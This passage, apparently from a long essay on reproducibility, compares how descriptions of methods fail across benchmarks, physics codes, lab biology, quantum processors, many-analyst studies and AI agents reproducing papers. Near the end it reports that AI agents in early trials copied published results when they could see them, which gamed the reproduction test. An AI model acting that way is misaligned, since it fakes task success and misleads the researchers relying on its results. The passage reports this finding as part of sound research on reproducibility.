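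They then checked twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for language models answering individual questions. They looked for five kinds of information: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold and computing environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each kind scored 1 if the paper or its public code disclosed it fully, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the other four averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models.

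None of the eight identified its computing environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of using the same one. Some named a software package to download, but its maintainers can replace the contents without changing the name. A company can also update the commercial model behind a name such as "gpt-4o", so a paper that doesn't give the date of its test may not identify the model it tested.

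Without the scaffold and environment category, the agent papers' average falls slightly, to 0.36, so the figures do not support Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that these papers scored lower partly because only they were scored on it. One person did all the audit's scoring, and the choice between 0.5 and 1 was sometimes close. Two of the agent papers were scored only from their abstracts and public code because the full text failed to load. More importantly, the audit counts missing details without testing whether they change results. The ten-point gap that prompted the audit could have come from the scaffolds, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not establish the cause.

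### Why some programs agree

Density-functional theory shows that different programs can reach almost the same answer. The theory predicts the properties of a material from the quantum mechanics of its electrons, and researchers have written many programs to apply it. In 2016 Lejaeghere and colleagues compared 15 of them, in 40 different configurations, on crystals of 71 chemical elements. For each crystal they calculated how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. They measured the disagreement between two programs, a and b, with a single number:

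Δ(a,b) = √⟨[E_a(V) − E_b(V)]²⟩.

Here E is the energy at volume V, the two curves are aligned at their lowest points, and the angle brackets mean an average over volumes within 6 per cent of a central value. According to *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022), the average Δ between widely used programs was about 0.001 eV, which is very small for this kind of calculation.

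In *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten for each of the first 96 elements. They used two especially precise programs to create reference results. The two programs' predicted crystal volumes differed by less than 0.1 per cent in 93 per cent of cases, and all but four crystals met the researchers' standard for good agreement.

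The researchers fixed some settings, including the smearing, and left others to each program. In a metal, electrons fill the available energy levels up to a sharp limit, and smearing blurs this limit to make the calculation easier. For an artificial crystal of erbium, one of the most sensitive cases, the energy curve can have two low points at very different volumes. The type and amount of smearing determine which one is lower, so two careful readers of a paper that omitted them could get very different volumes for the crystal. Reporting the amount without the type is still ambiguous, because a width of 61 thousandths of an electronvolt in one common type has about the same effect as a width of 157 thousandths in another.

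The same setting can have little effect on the results for one material and a large effect for another. Programs evaluate the electrons' behaviour on a grid of points, and Bosoni and colleagues tested a finer grid than they had specified. The predicted volume changed by less than 0.07 per cent for all but two of the 960 crystals. For one of those two, an oxide of rubidium, it changed by 3.7 per cent. The two programs agreed even though they did not always divide the electrons into inner and outer groups in the same way. A list of every difference between two programs would therefore be a poor guide to which differences change the results.

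The agreement is due to better programs as well as the shared protocol. In the 2016 comparison, programs agreed much better than they had a decade earlier. Schappals and colleagues point out that density-functional theory is a much larger field than their own, with about 15,000 papers a year at the time, so its programs get more testing. The comparisons covered a simple property under controlled conditions, so they do not show that two ordinary papers on the same material would agree. Bosoni and colleagues warn that a paper is essentially impossible to reproduce if it omits settings such as the grid, the smearing and the exact version of the approximations used for the inner electrons.

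Still, the comparison suggests that a numerical setting stops causing disagreement between programs if everyone uses the same value, or if each group refines it until the result no longer changes. Bosoni and colleagues used the same smearing in every program and refined the mathematical functions that each program uses to represent electrons. They also had a precise measure of disagreement and reference results to compare against, so they could find and correct problems.

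Refinement does not work for the other kinds of detail, so a reader needs the authors' actual choice, from either the paper or the code. Reading a graph more precisely will not reveal whether it shows g or g². Longer simulations could not have removed the error in the Berkeley code, because every burst of motion began with the wrong velocities. AI agents' scores do not approach those of an ideal scaffold as researchers improve their tests, because no such scaffold exists, so two groups with different scaffolds can both measure carefully and never agree.

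## What do descriptions of experiments leave out about calibration and operation?

The error in the supercooled-water dispute was in a program, so the Princeton group could find it once they had the code. A laboratory experiment has no equivalent file. Code can record how researchers analysed their data, and sometimes how they set an instrument, but the result also depends on the batch of a chemical, the condition of the machine and how someone handled the sample.

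For a calculation, the result y(c) depends only on the implementation c, apart from random numbers. For an experiment it is better to write

y(c, s),

where s is the state of the materials, instruments and surroundings. Two laboratories can carry out the same c and get different results because s differs. If someone discovers that part of s matters and writes it into the method, that part becomes part of c.

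### Stirring and rocking

*Sorting out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes a collaboration between two laboratories on opposite coasts of the United States to study the cell types in human breast tissue. Both used fluorescence-activated cell sorting (FACS), in which antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes stick to particular molecules on the cells and a machine measures how brightly each cell glows. The pattern across many cells is the sample's profile. The laboratories used what seemed to be the same methods, reagents and kind of tissue. Each got consistent profiles from its own samples, but the two sets of profiles didn't match.

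The two laboratories spent more than a year looking for the reason their profiles differed. Then researchers from both processed the same tissue side by side and saw that they were breaking it up differently. The tissue has to keep moving while enzymes digest the material that holds its cells together. One laboratory stirred it vigorously, while the other rocked it gently for much longer. When both treated the tissue the same way, the profiles agreed.

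Both treatments are reasonable, and a methods section that mentioned only "digestion with agitation" would fit either. Neither laboratory had thought of the agitation as a choice, so neither knew to ask about it, and comparing their written methods hadn't helped. The two laboratories were also collaborators who wanted to agree, an advantage that most people trying to repeat a published experiment don't have.

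### Worms in three laboratories

Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips tried to remove such differences in advance. Their laboratories, in California, New Jersey and Oregon, test whether chemicals extend the lives of *Caenorhabditis* worms. The basic measurement is a simple count, at regular intervals, of how many worms are still alive, but laboratories have different routines. *Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging* mentions differences in how they grow the bacteria that the worms eat and in how long they keep the growth medium before using it.

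*Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) describes what the three groups standardised. They kept the worms at 20 °C and 80 per cent humidity in the same model of incubator. They used the same reagents and strain of bacteria, and put 23 grams of agar in each litre of medium so that fewer worms would burrow. They added each chemical only after the bacteria had finished growing, and gave it only to adult worms. One laboratory supplied frozen worms to all three, and nobody used a population that had starved or been thawed within the previous three generations.

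The University of Oregon's *UO’s Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast* quotes the three leaders as saying that, after more than a year of pilot experiments, they had "almost completely eliminated systematic differences in worm survival across our labs". Lucanic and colleagues then measured the lifespans of 22 strains from three species and estimated how much of the variation came from each possible source.

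| Source of variation in lifespan | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Average difference between laboratories | about 0% |
| Differences between laboratories for particular species or strains | 7–8% |
| Differences between repeat trials in one laboratory | 9% |
| Differences between plates in one trial | 6% |
| Genetic differences between species and strains | 20% |
| Unexplained variation | 57% |

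Surprisingly, a laboratory that repeated the same assay a month later could get a result as different as if it had switched to another species. Some strains seemed to have two possible outcomes with little in between. In 25 trials of one strain across the three laboratories, the worms were short-lived in 13 and long-lived in 12. The evidence suggested that the investigator, the site, the batch of reagents, and overall temperature and humidity were not the cause. Something differed between trials, but nobody could add it to the protocol without knowing what it was.

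The groups took all these measurements after standardising their methods, so the measurements don't measure the improvement. The groups also changed everything at once, without testing which details mattered. Agreement between the three laboratories doesn't make their protocol the right one. Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, had lengthened worms' lives in earlier experiments but had no such effect in theirs. The earlier researchers had treated the worms from conception, which may explain the difference.

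A similar effort with fruit flies brought two laboratories' results close together. The laboratories used the same protocols and ordered supplies at the same time from the same companies. According to *Stochasticity in Dietary Restriction-Mediated Lifespan Outcomes in Drosophila* (2024), the median fly lived 53.7 days in one laboratory and 53.1 in the other.

### Asking the authors

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team planned to write a full protocol for each experiment and have it peer reviewed before starting work. They could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original authors for clarification (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

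The team needed few clarifications for 17 experiments, some for 77, moderate ones for 60, strong ones for 29 and extreme ones for 10. The description of one experiment that needed few clarifications lacked catalogue numbers, the density of the cells at one step and some settings for a chemical analysis. The description of one that needed extreme clarifications omitted how many tumour cells to inject into each mouse, how long to wait before measuring the cells' glow, and how to calculate the ratios in the results.

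The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments (41 per cent). For 61 experiments (32 per cent) they gave no help or didn't reply. When asked for details of one protocol, the authors answered that "a standard procedure was used". Larger requests tended to get less help, but the correlation was only −0.20, so the work involved in answering explains little of the difference in how helpful authors were.

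No description counted as complete, but the standard was strict. A missing catalogue number may not affect the result, and the team did not test which gaps did affect it. The count is therefore better evidence of how much a reader has to find out or guess than of how often a gap changes a finding.

Even a complete protocol often failed to work as written. The team published peer-reviewed protocols for 87 experiments and started 76 of them. Of those 76, 51 needed modifications, which the team carried out completely for 21. In one experiment, researchers injected mice with tumour cells engineered to glow and followed the original timetable. The disease progressed but they detected no glow, so they selected brighter cells and ran a pilot study to find a timetable that worked. In another, at least 80 per cent of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could begin. The team never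 reached that level, even with fresh cells and suggestions from the original authors, and eventually gave up without testing the original claim.

Errington and colleagues couldn't tell whether such failures came from a detail that everyone had overlooked, an unnoticed mistake of their own, or a flaw in the original finding. They completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because information was missing. Costs also rose, and some authors declined to share materials. For one experiment, the original authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made its own.

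### The sapphire measurements

In his study of the TEA laser, Collins met nobody who had built one from written sources alone. He later studied what members of two laboratories working on sapphire learned from each other during visits.

The laboratories were measuring the quality factor, Q, which describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. If a crystal vibrates at frequency f, its vibrations shrink to about 37 per cent of their original size in a time

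t = Q/(πf).

A group in Moscow reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. Its small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that Q the vibrations would take about 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of their initial amplitude. For some 20 years nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes at the same frequency. The difference mattered to designers of gravitational-wave detectors, who wanted mirrors with a very high Q.

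To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes Q look too low, and few mistakes make it look too high. A low value could therefore come from a poor crystal or poor technique, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

Researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and in three weeks the Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions without getting a Q above 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after a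 week's work they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West.

Watching Checkhov had changed how the Glasgow group worked. They had been using steel piano wire, in lengths like those planned for a full-size detector. He used fine Chinese silk and kept it very short, so the thread was less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy. The group had tended to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, but he kept making tiny adjustments for days.

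He also greased the thread, with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow researchers found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease, and began recording in the notebook whose grease they had used.

A 1985 book by the Moscow group had already described some of this. It recommended a fatty film where the thread touched the crystal, and gave pork fat as an example, but didn't say how much to use. The amount matters because the thread sticks and slips if there is too little grease, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic.

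### Can someone write the missing knowledge down?

Collins argues that some tacit knowledge passes only through personal contact. He accepts that habits whose importance nobody had recognised can be written down once someone finds that they matter. He makes the stronger claim only for abilities like speaking a native language, which people learn through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. The sapphire study doesn't test that claim, because he found no sign that any knowledge of this kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the same scientific background.

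Most of the known details in these cases can each be stated in a sentence, such as keeping the laser's wire short, rocking the tissue instead of stirring it, or hanging the crystal on a short silk thread. The three worm laboratories came to agree largely by following written procedures. In the cancer project, one group of authors supplied the missing mouse strains, injection details and microscope settings on request.

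The right amount of grease is harder to put into words. A Glasgow researcher judged it from the look of the band that the thread left on the crystal. A laboratory could try weighing the thread before and after greasing it, but Collins doesn't report that anyone did. His account shows that the knowledge was unwritten, without showing that nobody could write it down. He mentions that an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire. If so, a visit was not the only way to learn, although that group also needed to know that the result was possible. "Once you know it will go you can do it," a physicist told Collins, making much the same point about helium-neon lasers.

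The reply is weaker when nobody has identified the missing detail. Two cooperating laboratories took more than a year to notice the difference in stirring, and the worm researchers still could not explain why their repeat trials differed. Sensors can automatically log only the laboratory conditions that someone has decided to measure.

People can also blame the wrong detail when a replication fails. Before the cancer team tested a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, peer reviewers raised no concern about its plan to use some cell lines that the original study had not used. When the results failed to match, reviewers blamed the cell lines. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, though the original study had used the same timing. The cell lines may explain the difference, but only another experiment could establish that. The evidence about stirring is stronger, because the two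 laboratories changed the treatment and the profiles then matched.

Collins suggests that papers should at least report how difficult an experiment was. His invented example is a group that needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, and now needs about seven runs for each new sample. From these figures, a reader would know not to give up after twenty attempts, though they still wouldn't know details of technique such as how to grease a thread.

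### A quantum processor that changes between runs

The same program can give different results when run twice on a cloud quantum processor, because the machine's qubits, the units that store and process information, change over time. Engineers regularly recalibrate the qubits and publish their error rates.

Hellstern and Maussner (2026), in *Instanton tunnelling as a verifiable benchmark for digital quantum simulation*, used two IBM processors to simulate a particle that moves back and forth between two wells by quantum tunnelling. The probability that it is still in its original well at time t is

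P(t) = cos²(ΔE t/2),

where ΔE is the difference between its two lowest energies, in units that leave out Planck's constant. They measured P at 14 times and fitted the curve to find ΔE. An ordinary computer gives the exact answer for their eight-qubit version, 0.3069, so they could see how far each run was from the truth.

The results of nine runs on one processor in September and October 2026 had a range of 6.39 per cent, while the average results from the two processors differed by only 3.17 per cent. A range tends to grow with more runs, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the day of the run clearly mattered. When Hellstern and Maussner alternated between the processors in a single session, the difference was 7.0 per cent, but the first processor was near the bottom of its own range that morning. They concluded that they had not established a difference in ΔE between the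 two processors.

A researcher who did the experiment only once would have had no warning of this. The statistical error of a single run was about 0.40 per cent, but the standard deviation across runs was 2.68 per cent. (Hellstern and Maussner left out a tenth run because its data contained a physically impossible jump; including it raises the standard deviation to 2.86 per cent.) Repeating the experiment immediately wouldn't have helped much, because runs a few minutes apart agreed to within their statistical error.

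The change wasn't visible in the published median calibration either. The median was identical for all four runs on the first day, even though the earliest run differed by 3.24 per cent from the three that followed about ten hours later. A median describes the whole processor, so it can stay the same while the few qubits in use get better or worse.

The physical qubits that a program runs on can also change. A program refers to its qubits by number, and software called a transpiler assigns each number to a physical qubit on the chip. Given the same program and random seed, the transpiler chose different physical qubits for the first run than for the later three, which suggests that the data for individual qubits had changed even though the medians had not. The different results could therefore come from the choice of physical qubits (*qubit placement*) or from changes in the same qubits over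 time (*drift*).

Hellstern and Maussner separated the effects of drift and qubit placement in November by fixing the physical qubits. A September run on these qubits had given a ΔE 0.67 per cent below the exact value. Four November runs on the same qubits were between 4.0 and 8.9 per cent above it, and two of them, 64 minutes apart, differed by 2.4 percentage points. Placement can't explain these differences, because the qubits didn't change. Three minutes after the last of the four runs, they let the transpiler choose the qubits, and the result changed by 3.0 percentage points. Drift and placement therefore had effects of similar size, though the estimate for placement comes from a single comparison.

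The settings that a methods section normally lists may matter less than the calibration and operating details it omits. Hellstern and Maussner repeated one run with two standard forms of error suppression switched off. The deviation changed from +2.16 to −0.38 per cent, a change no larger than the usual variation between runs.

They recommend reporting which physical qubits were used and their calibration. This would help a reader explain a different result, but it would not return the processor to its state that September. They also recommend repeating the experiment in at least two separate sessions and calculating the error from the session averages, so that the error bar includes the effect of changes that experimenters can't control or describe.

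### Rebuilding experiments with an AI agent

An AI agent can look up a machine's current condition just before an experiment, so the paper doesn't have to supply it. In *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this for processors that hold individual atoms in a chosen pattern and control them with lasers. Three of the four authors work for Pasqal, which makes the processors. The agent turns a paper into a structured file of atom positions, laser settings and measurements. It then retrieves the processor's current limits and noise levels, simulates the experiment, and submits it once a researcher approves.

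The researchers first tried to rebuild a 2019 experiment by Keesling and colleagues, in which a row of 51 atoms settled into a repeating pattern. They deliberately asked for a version they knew the processor couldn't produce, and the agent correctly identified the obstacle. For a simpler pattern, the agent had jobs running in less than an hour, after three messages from the researchers. In the original experiment, the pattern's regularity faded over a typical distance of 3.9 atoms. The distance was 4.2 on both of Pasqal's processors, but the researchers had used rings of 56 and 96 atoms instead of a row. The match shows that the result holds with a different layout and equipment, but it doesn't show that the 2019 paper described every step.

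The agent made more serious mistakes in the other two projects. One started from a theoretical paper that described four quantities to measure. The agent kept two of them, and one could not distinguish the predicted pattern from any other arrangement with the same number of excited atoms. The program ran without errors and the data looked plausible, so only a specialist noticed. It took 43 exchanges to get the experiment right. In the other project, the agent attributed results that broke the rules of the problem to the hardware, but the cause was that the lists of atoms and measurements were in different orders. Neither mistake came from missing calibration data, and in the first case the right quantity was in the paper.

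Dalyac and colleagues also had an agent survey 633 theoretical papers about this type of processor. It could not classify 107 because the files were unreadable or lacked detail. Of the other 526, it judged 258 to be within reach of Pasqal's current machines, and 225 of those to be complete enough to turn directly into an experiment. The remaining 33 needed some adaptation, such as choosing a laser schedule or what to measure. Most of the papers judged out of reach needed hardware that Pasqal does not yet offer publicly, so 225 out of 526 is not the proportion with complete descriptions.

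Among the papers that the machines could handle, 87 per cent passed, compared with none of the 193 cancer experiments, but the standards were very different. The cancer team needed every detail of a procedure one laboratory had carried out by hand. A theoretical paper for a Pasqal processor needs only the arrangement of atoms, the laser pulses and the measurement, because the company's staff and software take care of the rest. The agent also judged the papers by reading them and making rough calculations, without running the experiments, and a description that looks complete can still lead an agent to measure the wrong quantity.

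## Do researchers agree more when they are told more?

The three worm laboratories standardised everything at once, so their agreement can't show which instructions helped. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) added instructions in stages. They had 146 teams of researchers complete the same task three times, with less freedom each time.

The task concerned DACA, a US programme that began in 2012 and gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children temporary permission to work. Each team used a large annual population survey to estimate how much eligibility changed a person's chance of working full-time. In the first stage, the teams chose almost everything themselves. In the second, the organisers told them to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who met every condition except age, and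 to measure how the gap in full-time work between the groups changed after the programme began. In the third, the research design stayed the same, but the organisers supplied cleaned data with each person already assigned to a group.

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results. The weighted version gives more weight to estimates with small reported standard errors.

| | Few constraints | Prescribed design | Prescribed design and cleaned data |
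|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range, weighted | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes (people) | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Teams reporting a statistically significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |

More instruction made the samples much more alike, but the estimates spread out before they came together.

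### Why the prescribed design didn't help

The main reason seems to be that many teams did not follow the design exactly. An instruction that only some teams follow can increase disagreement. Suppose eight of ten teams get an answer of 3 and two get 6, so the interquartile range is zero. If a new instruction changes the answer of four of the eight to 6, the interquartile range rises to 3. It returns to zero only if at least two of the remaining four also change to 6.

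Something similar happened in the second stage, where the estimates formed two clusters. One resembled the first-stage results and the other what most teams would later find with the cleaned data. Teams that had applied the definition of the eligible group exactly were more likely to be in the second cluster. Huntington-Klein and Portner say that 20 to 25 per cent of teams applied it exactly, but their breakdown by field adds up to 47 of 145 teams, or 32 per cent. They looked for this explanation for the clusters only after seeing them, so it is less secure than their planned comparisons.

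Some departures were clearly mistakes. The programme required people to have finished high school or served in the military, but 11 teams did not apply this rule to the eligible group. Four other teams seem to have misread the survey's codes and selected people who were not veterans.

Other departures are harder to classify. Applicants had to have lived in the United States since 15 June 2007, but the teams had only the year of arrival, so they could not tell whether someone who arrived in 2007 qualified. For the eligible group, 44 teams required arrival before 2007 and 58 also accepted arrival in 2007. Both rules are reasonable, but Huntington-Klein and Portner appear to treat the first as correct. If so, they counted some reasonable interpretations as failures to follow instructions.

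The smaller samples may also have contributed. The median sample fell from about 180,000 people to about 25,000, and including or excluding a few thousand people matters more in a small sample. The ratio of the unweighted interquartile range to the median standard error fell at every stage, from 5.3 to 3.1 to 1.5. But Huntington-Klein and Portner warn against relying on such ratios, because a smaller sample increases the standard error whether or not researchers agree more.

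### What cleaned data did and didn't settle

With cleaned data, almost every team analysed the same 17,382 people, or three fewer if they dropped those with no education recorded. The teams still chose their own control variables, the other characteristics that an analysis adjusts for, and rarely chose the same ones. The 435 submissions across all three stages used 333 different sets of controls. The form of a control also varied, so a team could, for example, treat age as a straight-line trend or estimate a separate effect for each year of age.

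Agreement improved only in the middle of the distribution. In the last stage, one team estimated that eligibility reduced full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another estimated an increase of 65 points. The standard deviation, which is sensitive to such outliers, was about 10 points in all three stages, and none of the planned tests found a significant change in the variance of the estimates. The evidence that cleaned data brought the estimates together is therefore suggestive, while the evidence on sample sizes is strong.

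Teams can also agree on a wrong result. The median rose from 3.2 to 5.0 points when the organisers supplied the data. If the organisers had made a mistake in cleaning it, every team would have worked from the same flawed data, and the results would have looked just as consistent.

The organisers also tested whether feedback helps, by randomly assigning two-thirds of the researchers to review one another's work after each stage. The feedback had no consistent effect on agreement. Researchers didn't have to respond to their reviewer, and fewer than 30 revised their work at any stage.

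### When every team chooses freely

Most studies of this kind have only the equivalent of the first stage. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test, and no two teams used the same sequence of steps. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, and each hypothesis was that activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task.

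Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues concluded that this flexibility can substantially affect scientific conclusions. They also ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on the outcome. The bettors, even those who had worked with the data, overestimated how many findings would be significant.

The study did not vary the instructions, so it can't show whether more detail would have reduced the disagreement. Teams chose whether to start from the raw scans or from a version the organisers had processed, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the processed data with other differences between the teams.

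The spread among such teams is an upper guide to specification noise. The teams had a question but no description of a method, whereas a paper rules out many of their choices by naming its software, its statistical model and its rules for excluding data. Let C(Q) be the set of reasonable ways to answer question Q. If paper P answers the same question with a reasonable method, its admissible set C(P) lies inside C(Q), and so

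max y(c) − min y(c) over C(P) ≤ max y(c) − min y(c) over C(Q).

This holds for the full range, but not for the interquartile range, which depends on how many teams make each choice. The observed spread is also only a rough estimate of the right-hand side. It can be too wide if teams make mistakes, or too narrow if no team tries one of the reasonable methods.

### One person and 255 papers

In an earlier study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted an attempt as successful if he could confirm at least three-quarters of the paper's claims with his own code, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

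Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses before training a model) or had more tables, and less often with papers that had more equations per page. He also succeeded less often when a paper outlined its algorithm in terse, high-level steps than when it gave no outline, perhaps because readers had to search the rest of the paper for the details. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers. Neither the year of publication nor the release of the authors' code made a significant difference.

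Readability had the strongest association, but Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before completing an implementation. That count partly measures how hard the paper was to reimplement, so it can't explain the difficulty.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers he was trying to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. The papers he asked about were probably harder than average, since he reproduced 46 per cent of them and 68 per cent of the rest.

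The main weakness is that one person made every attempt. Raff chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing, and some described well-known methods that he could also look up in lecture notes. He reproduced none of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness, and cautions that he is not an expert in every topic. With only one reproducer, readers can't tell whether an attempt failed because the paper left something out or because he lacked the necessary knowledge. He didn't record why each attempt failed, but recalled ambiguous notation, omitted steps, missing hyperparameters and formulas whose derivatives he had to work out himself.

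### Do AI analysts disagree as much as people?

Researchers can now give the same dataset to hundreds of AI agents, which would be very expensive with people. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, repeated a study in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. For most of the outcomes the human teams had studied, the agents' estimates were distributed similarly to those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Claude Code's estimates were more tightly bunched for three of the seven outcomes, including a combined measure of support.

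Agents can reach a similar overall verdict to human researchers but differ in how they disagree among themselves. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reused a dataset that 29 human teams had analysed to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In its comparison, 76 per cent of the human analyses and 86 per cent of the agents' analyses concluded that they do. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly in strength, whereas the agents' conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no.

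Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced much of the disagreement to a few choices. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one American fund and six questions, modelled on a finance study with 164 human teams. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. The interquartile range was 10.7 percentage points across all the agents but no more than 0.25 among those using the same measure. Specifying "dollar" or "share" volume in the question would probably have removed nearly all of the disagreement.

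The agents also used fewer methods than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58 per cent of the human teams had chosen, though Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have favoured a trend line. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, and the range for volume fell to 1.7 points, even though the question was just as ambiguous as before. Agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence that a text is clear.

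### Giving AI analysts more information

More information can make agents agree for bad reasons. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports from an earlier round, and within some groups of methods the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99 per cent. But 87 per cent of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have copied the examples rather than worked out which measure was better.

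The wording of a request can also push results in one direction. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets and told every AI agent exactly which quantity to estimate. Even so, for a question about television news and political views, analyses that passed an automated check found effects in both directions. They also varied the tone of the prompt, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most skeptical one.

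In a test much closer to reproducing a paper, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 teams in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's own, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. Specification noise seems to have been small for that description, even though the 29 teams had disagreed about the question.

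Alizadeh and colleagues varied the amount of information more systematically, asking agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and social policy at five levels of detail. Given only the methods, Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69 per cent of the coefficients and Codex 78 per cent, but they matched almost none of the exact numbers. Given the model specification and the published results, Codex matched 39 per cent of the numbers exactly on average, while Claude Code stayed below 1 per cent. Both matched all the numbers once they had the original code.

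The paper and its supplement left out four decisions about the sample. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in a question about household income. How an agent made these choices could change the number of people in an analysis by about 1,000.

### What caused the agreement?

Raff's study can show only which features of a paper correlate with successful reproduction. A paper that lists its hyperparameters may also be clearer in many other ways, so adding a list to an unclear paper might not make it easier to reproduce.

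Huntington-Klein and Portner changed the instructions between stages, but every team went through the stages in the same order and no group repeated the first stage for comparison, so practice could explain part of any change. The first-stage instructions also left out the education rule by mistake, so the second stage changed who was eligible as well as the research design. Giving teams cleaned data was a simpler change, but it removed both mistakes and reasonable differences, so the fall in the interquartile range from 4.0 to 2.4 points doesn't show how much of the earlier disagreement came from each.

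Practice can't explain the results of Alizadeh and colleagues, because their agents had no memory of earlier runs. Their experiment is good evidence that access to the code made exact reproduction possible. But the code specified all four sample decisions, the software routine and the rounding at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference any one of them made.

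## When an AI agent fails to reproduce a result, is the paper or the agent at fault?

The agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested matched every published number once they had the original code, so their failures without the code must have come from the written description or from how they used it. Kohler and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate these two causes in an April 2026 study, which they later revised. Other researchers had already successfully rerun the original code for all 48 papers in the study, so a mismatch couldn't mean that the published numbers were unobtainable.

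### Tracing a wrong number back to its source

The study had four steps. First, a language model read each paper and wrote a structured description of its data and methods, leaving out the results. It also made an empty copy of each results table. Second, an agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a Python program to fill in each table. It was not allowed to consult the paper or the original code, because agents in early trials had often copied the published results when they could see them. Third, an ordinary program compared the tables cell by cell with the originals. Fourth, a separate agent running GPT-5.4 looked for the cause of the errors, with access to everything, including the paper and the original code.

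A detail passes through three stages before reaching the agent's program. The authors describe their code in the paper, the language model summarises the paper (the extraction stage), and the agent writes new code from the summary. The GPT-5.4 judge looked for the stage at which the detail was lost or changed. If the original code contained a step that the paper omitted or contradicted, the judge attributed the error to the paper. If the paper described the step but the summary didn't, the judge attributed the error to extraction. If the summary described the step but the agent did something else, the judge attributed the error to the agent. Missing data had its own category.

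The 48 papers contained 222 usable tables and 5,149 regression coefficients. The best performer was GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode. It got the sign right for 91 per cent of the coefficients it produced, and more than 80 per cent differed from the original coefficient by no more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. (Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68 per cent of the time.) In another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the same model got only 75 per cent of the signs right. Both scaffolds worked from the same papers, so the papers can't account for that difference.

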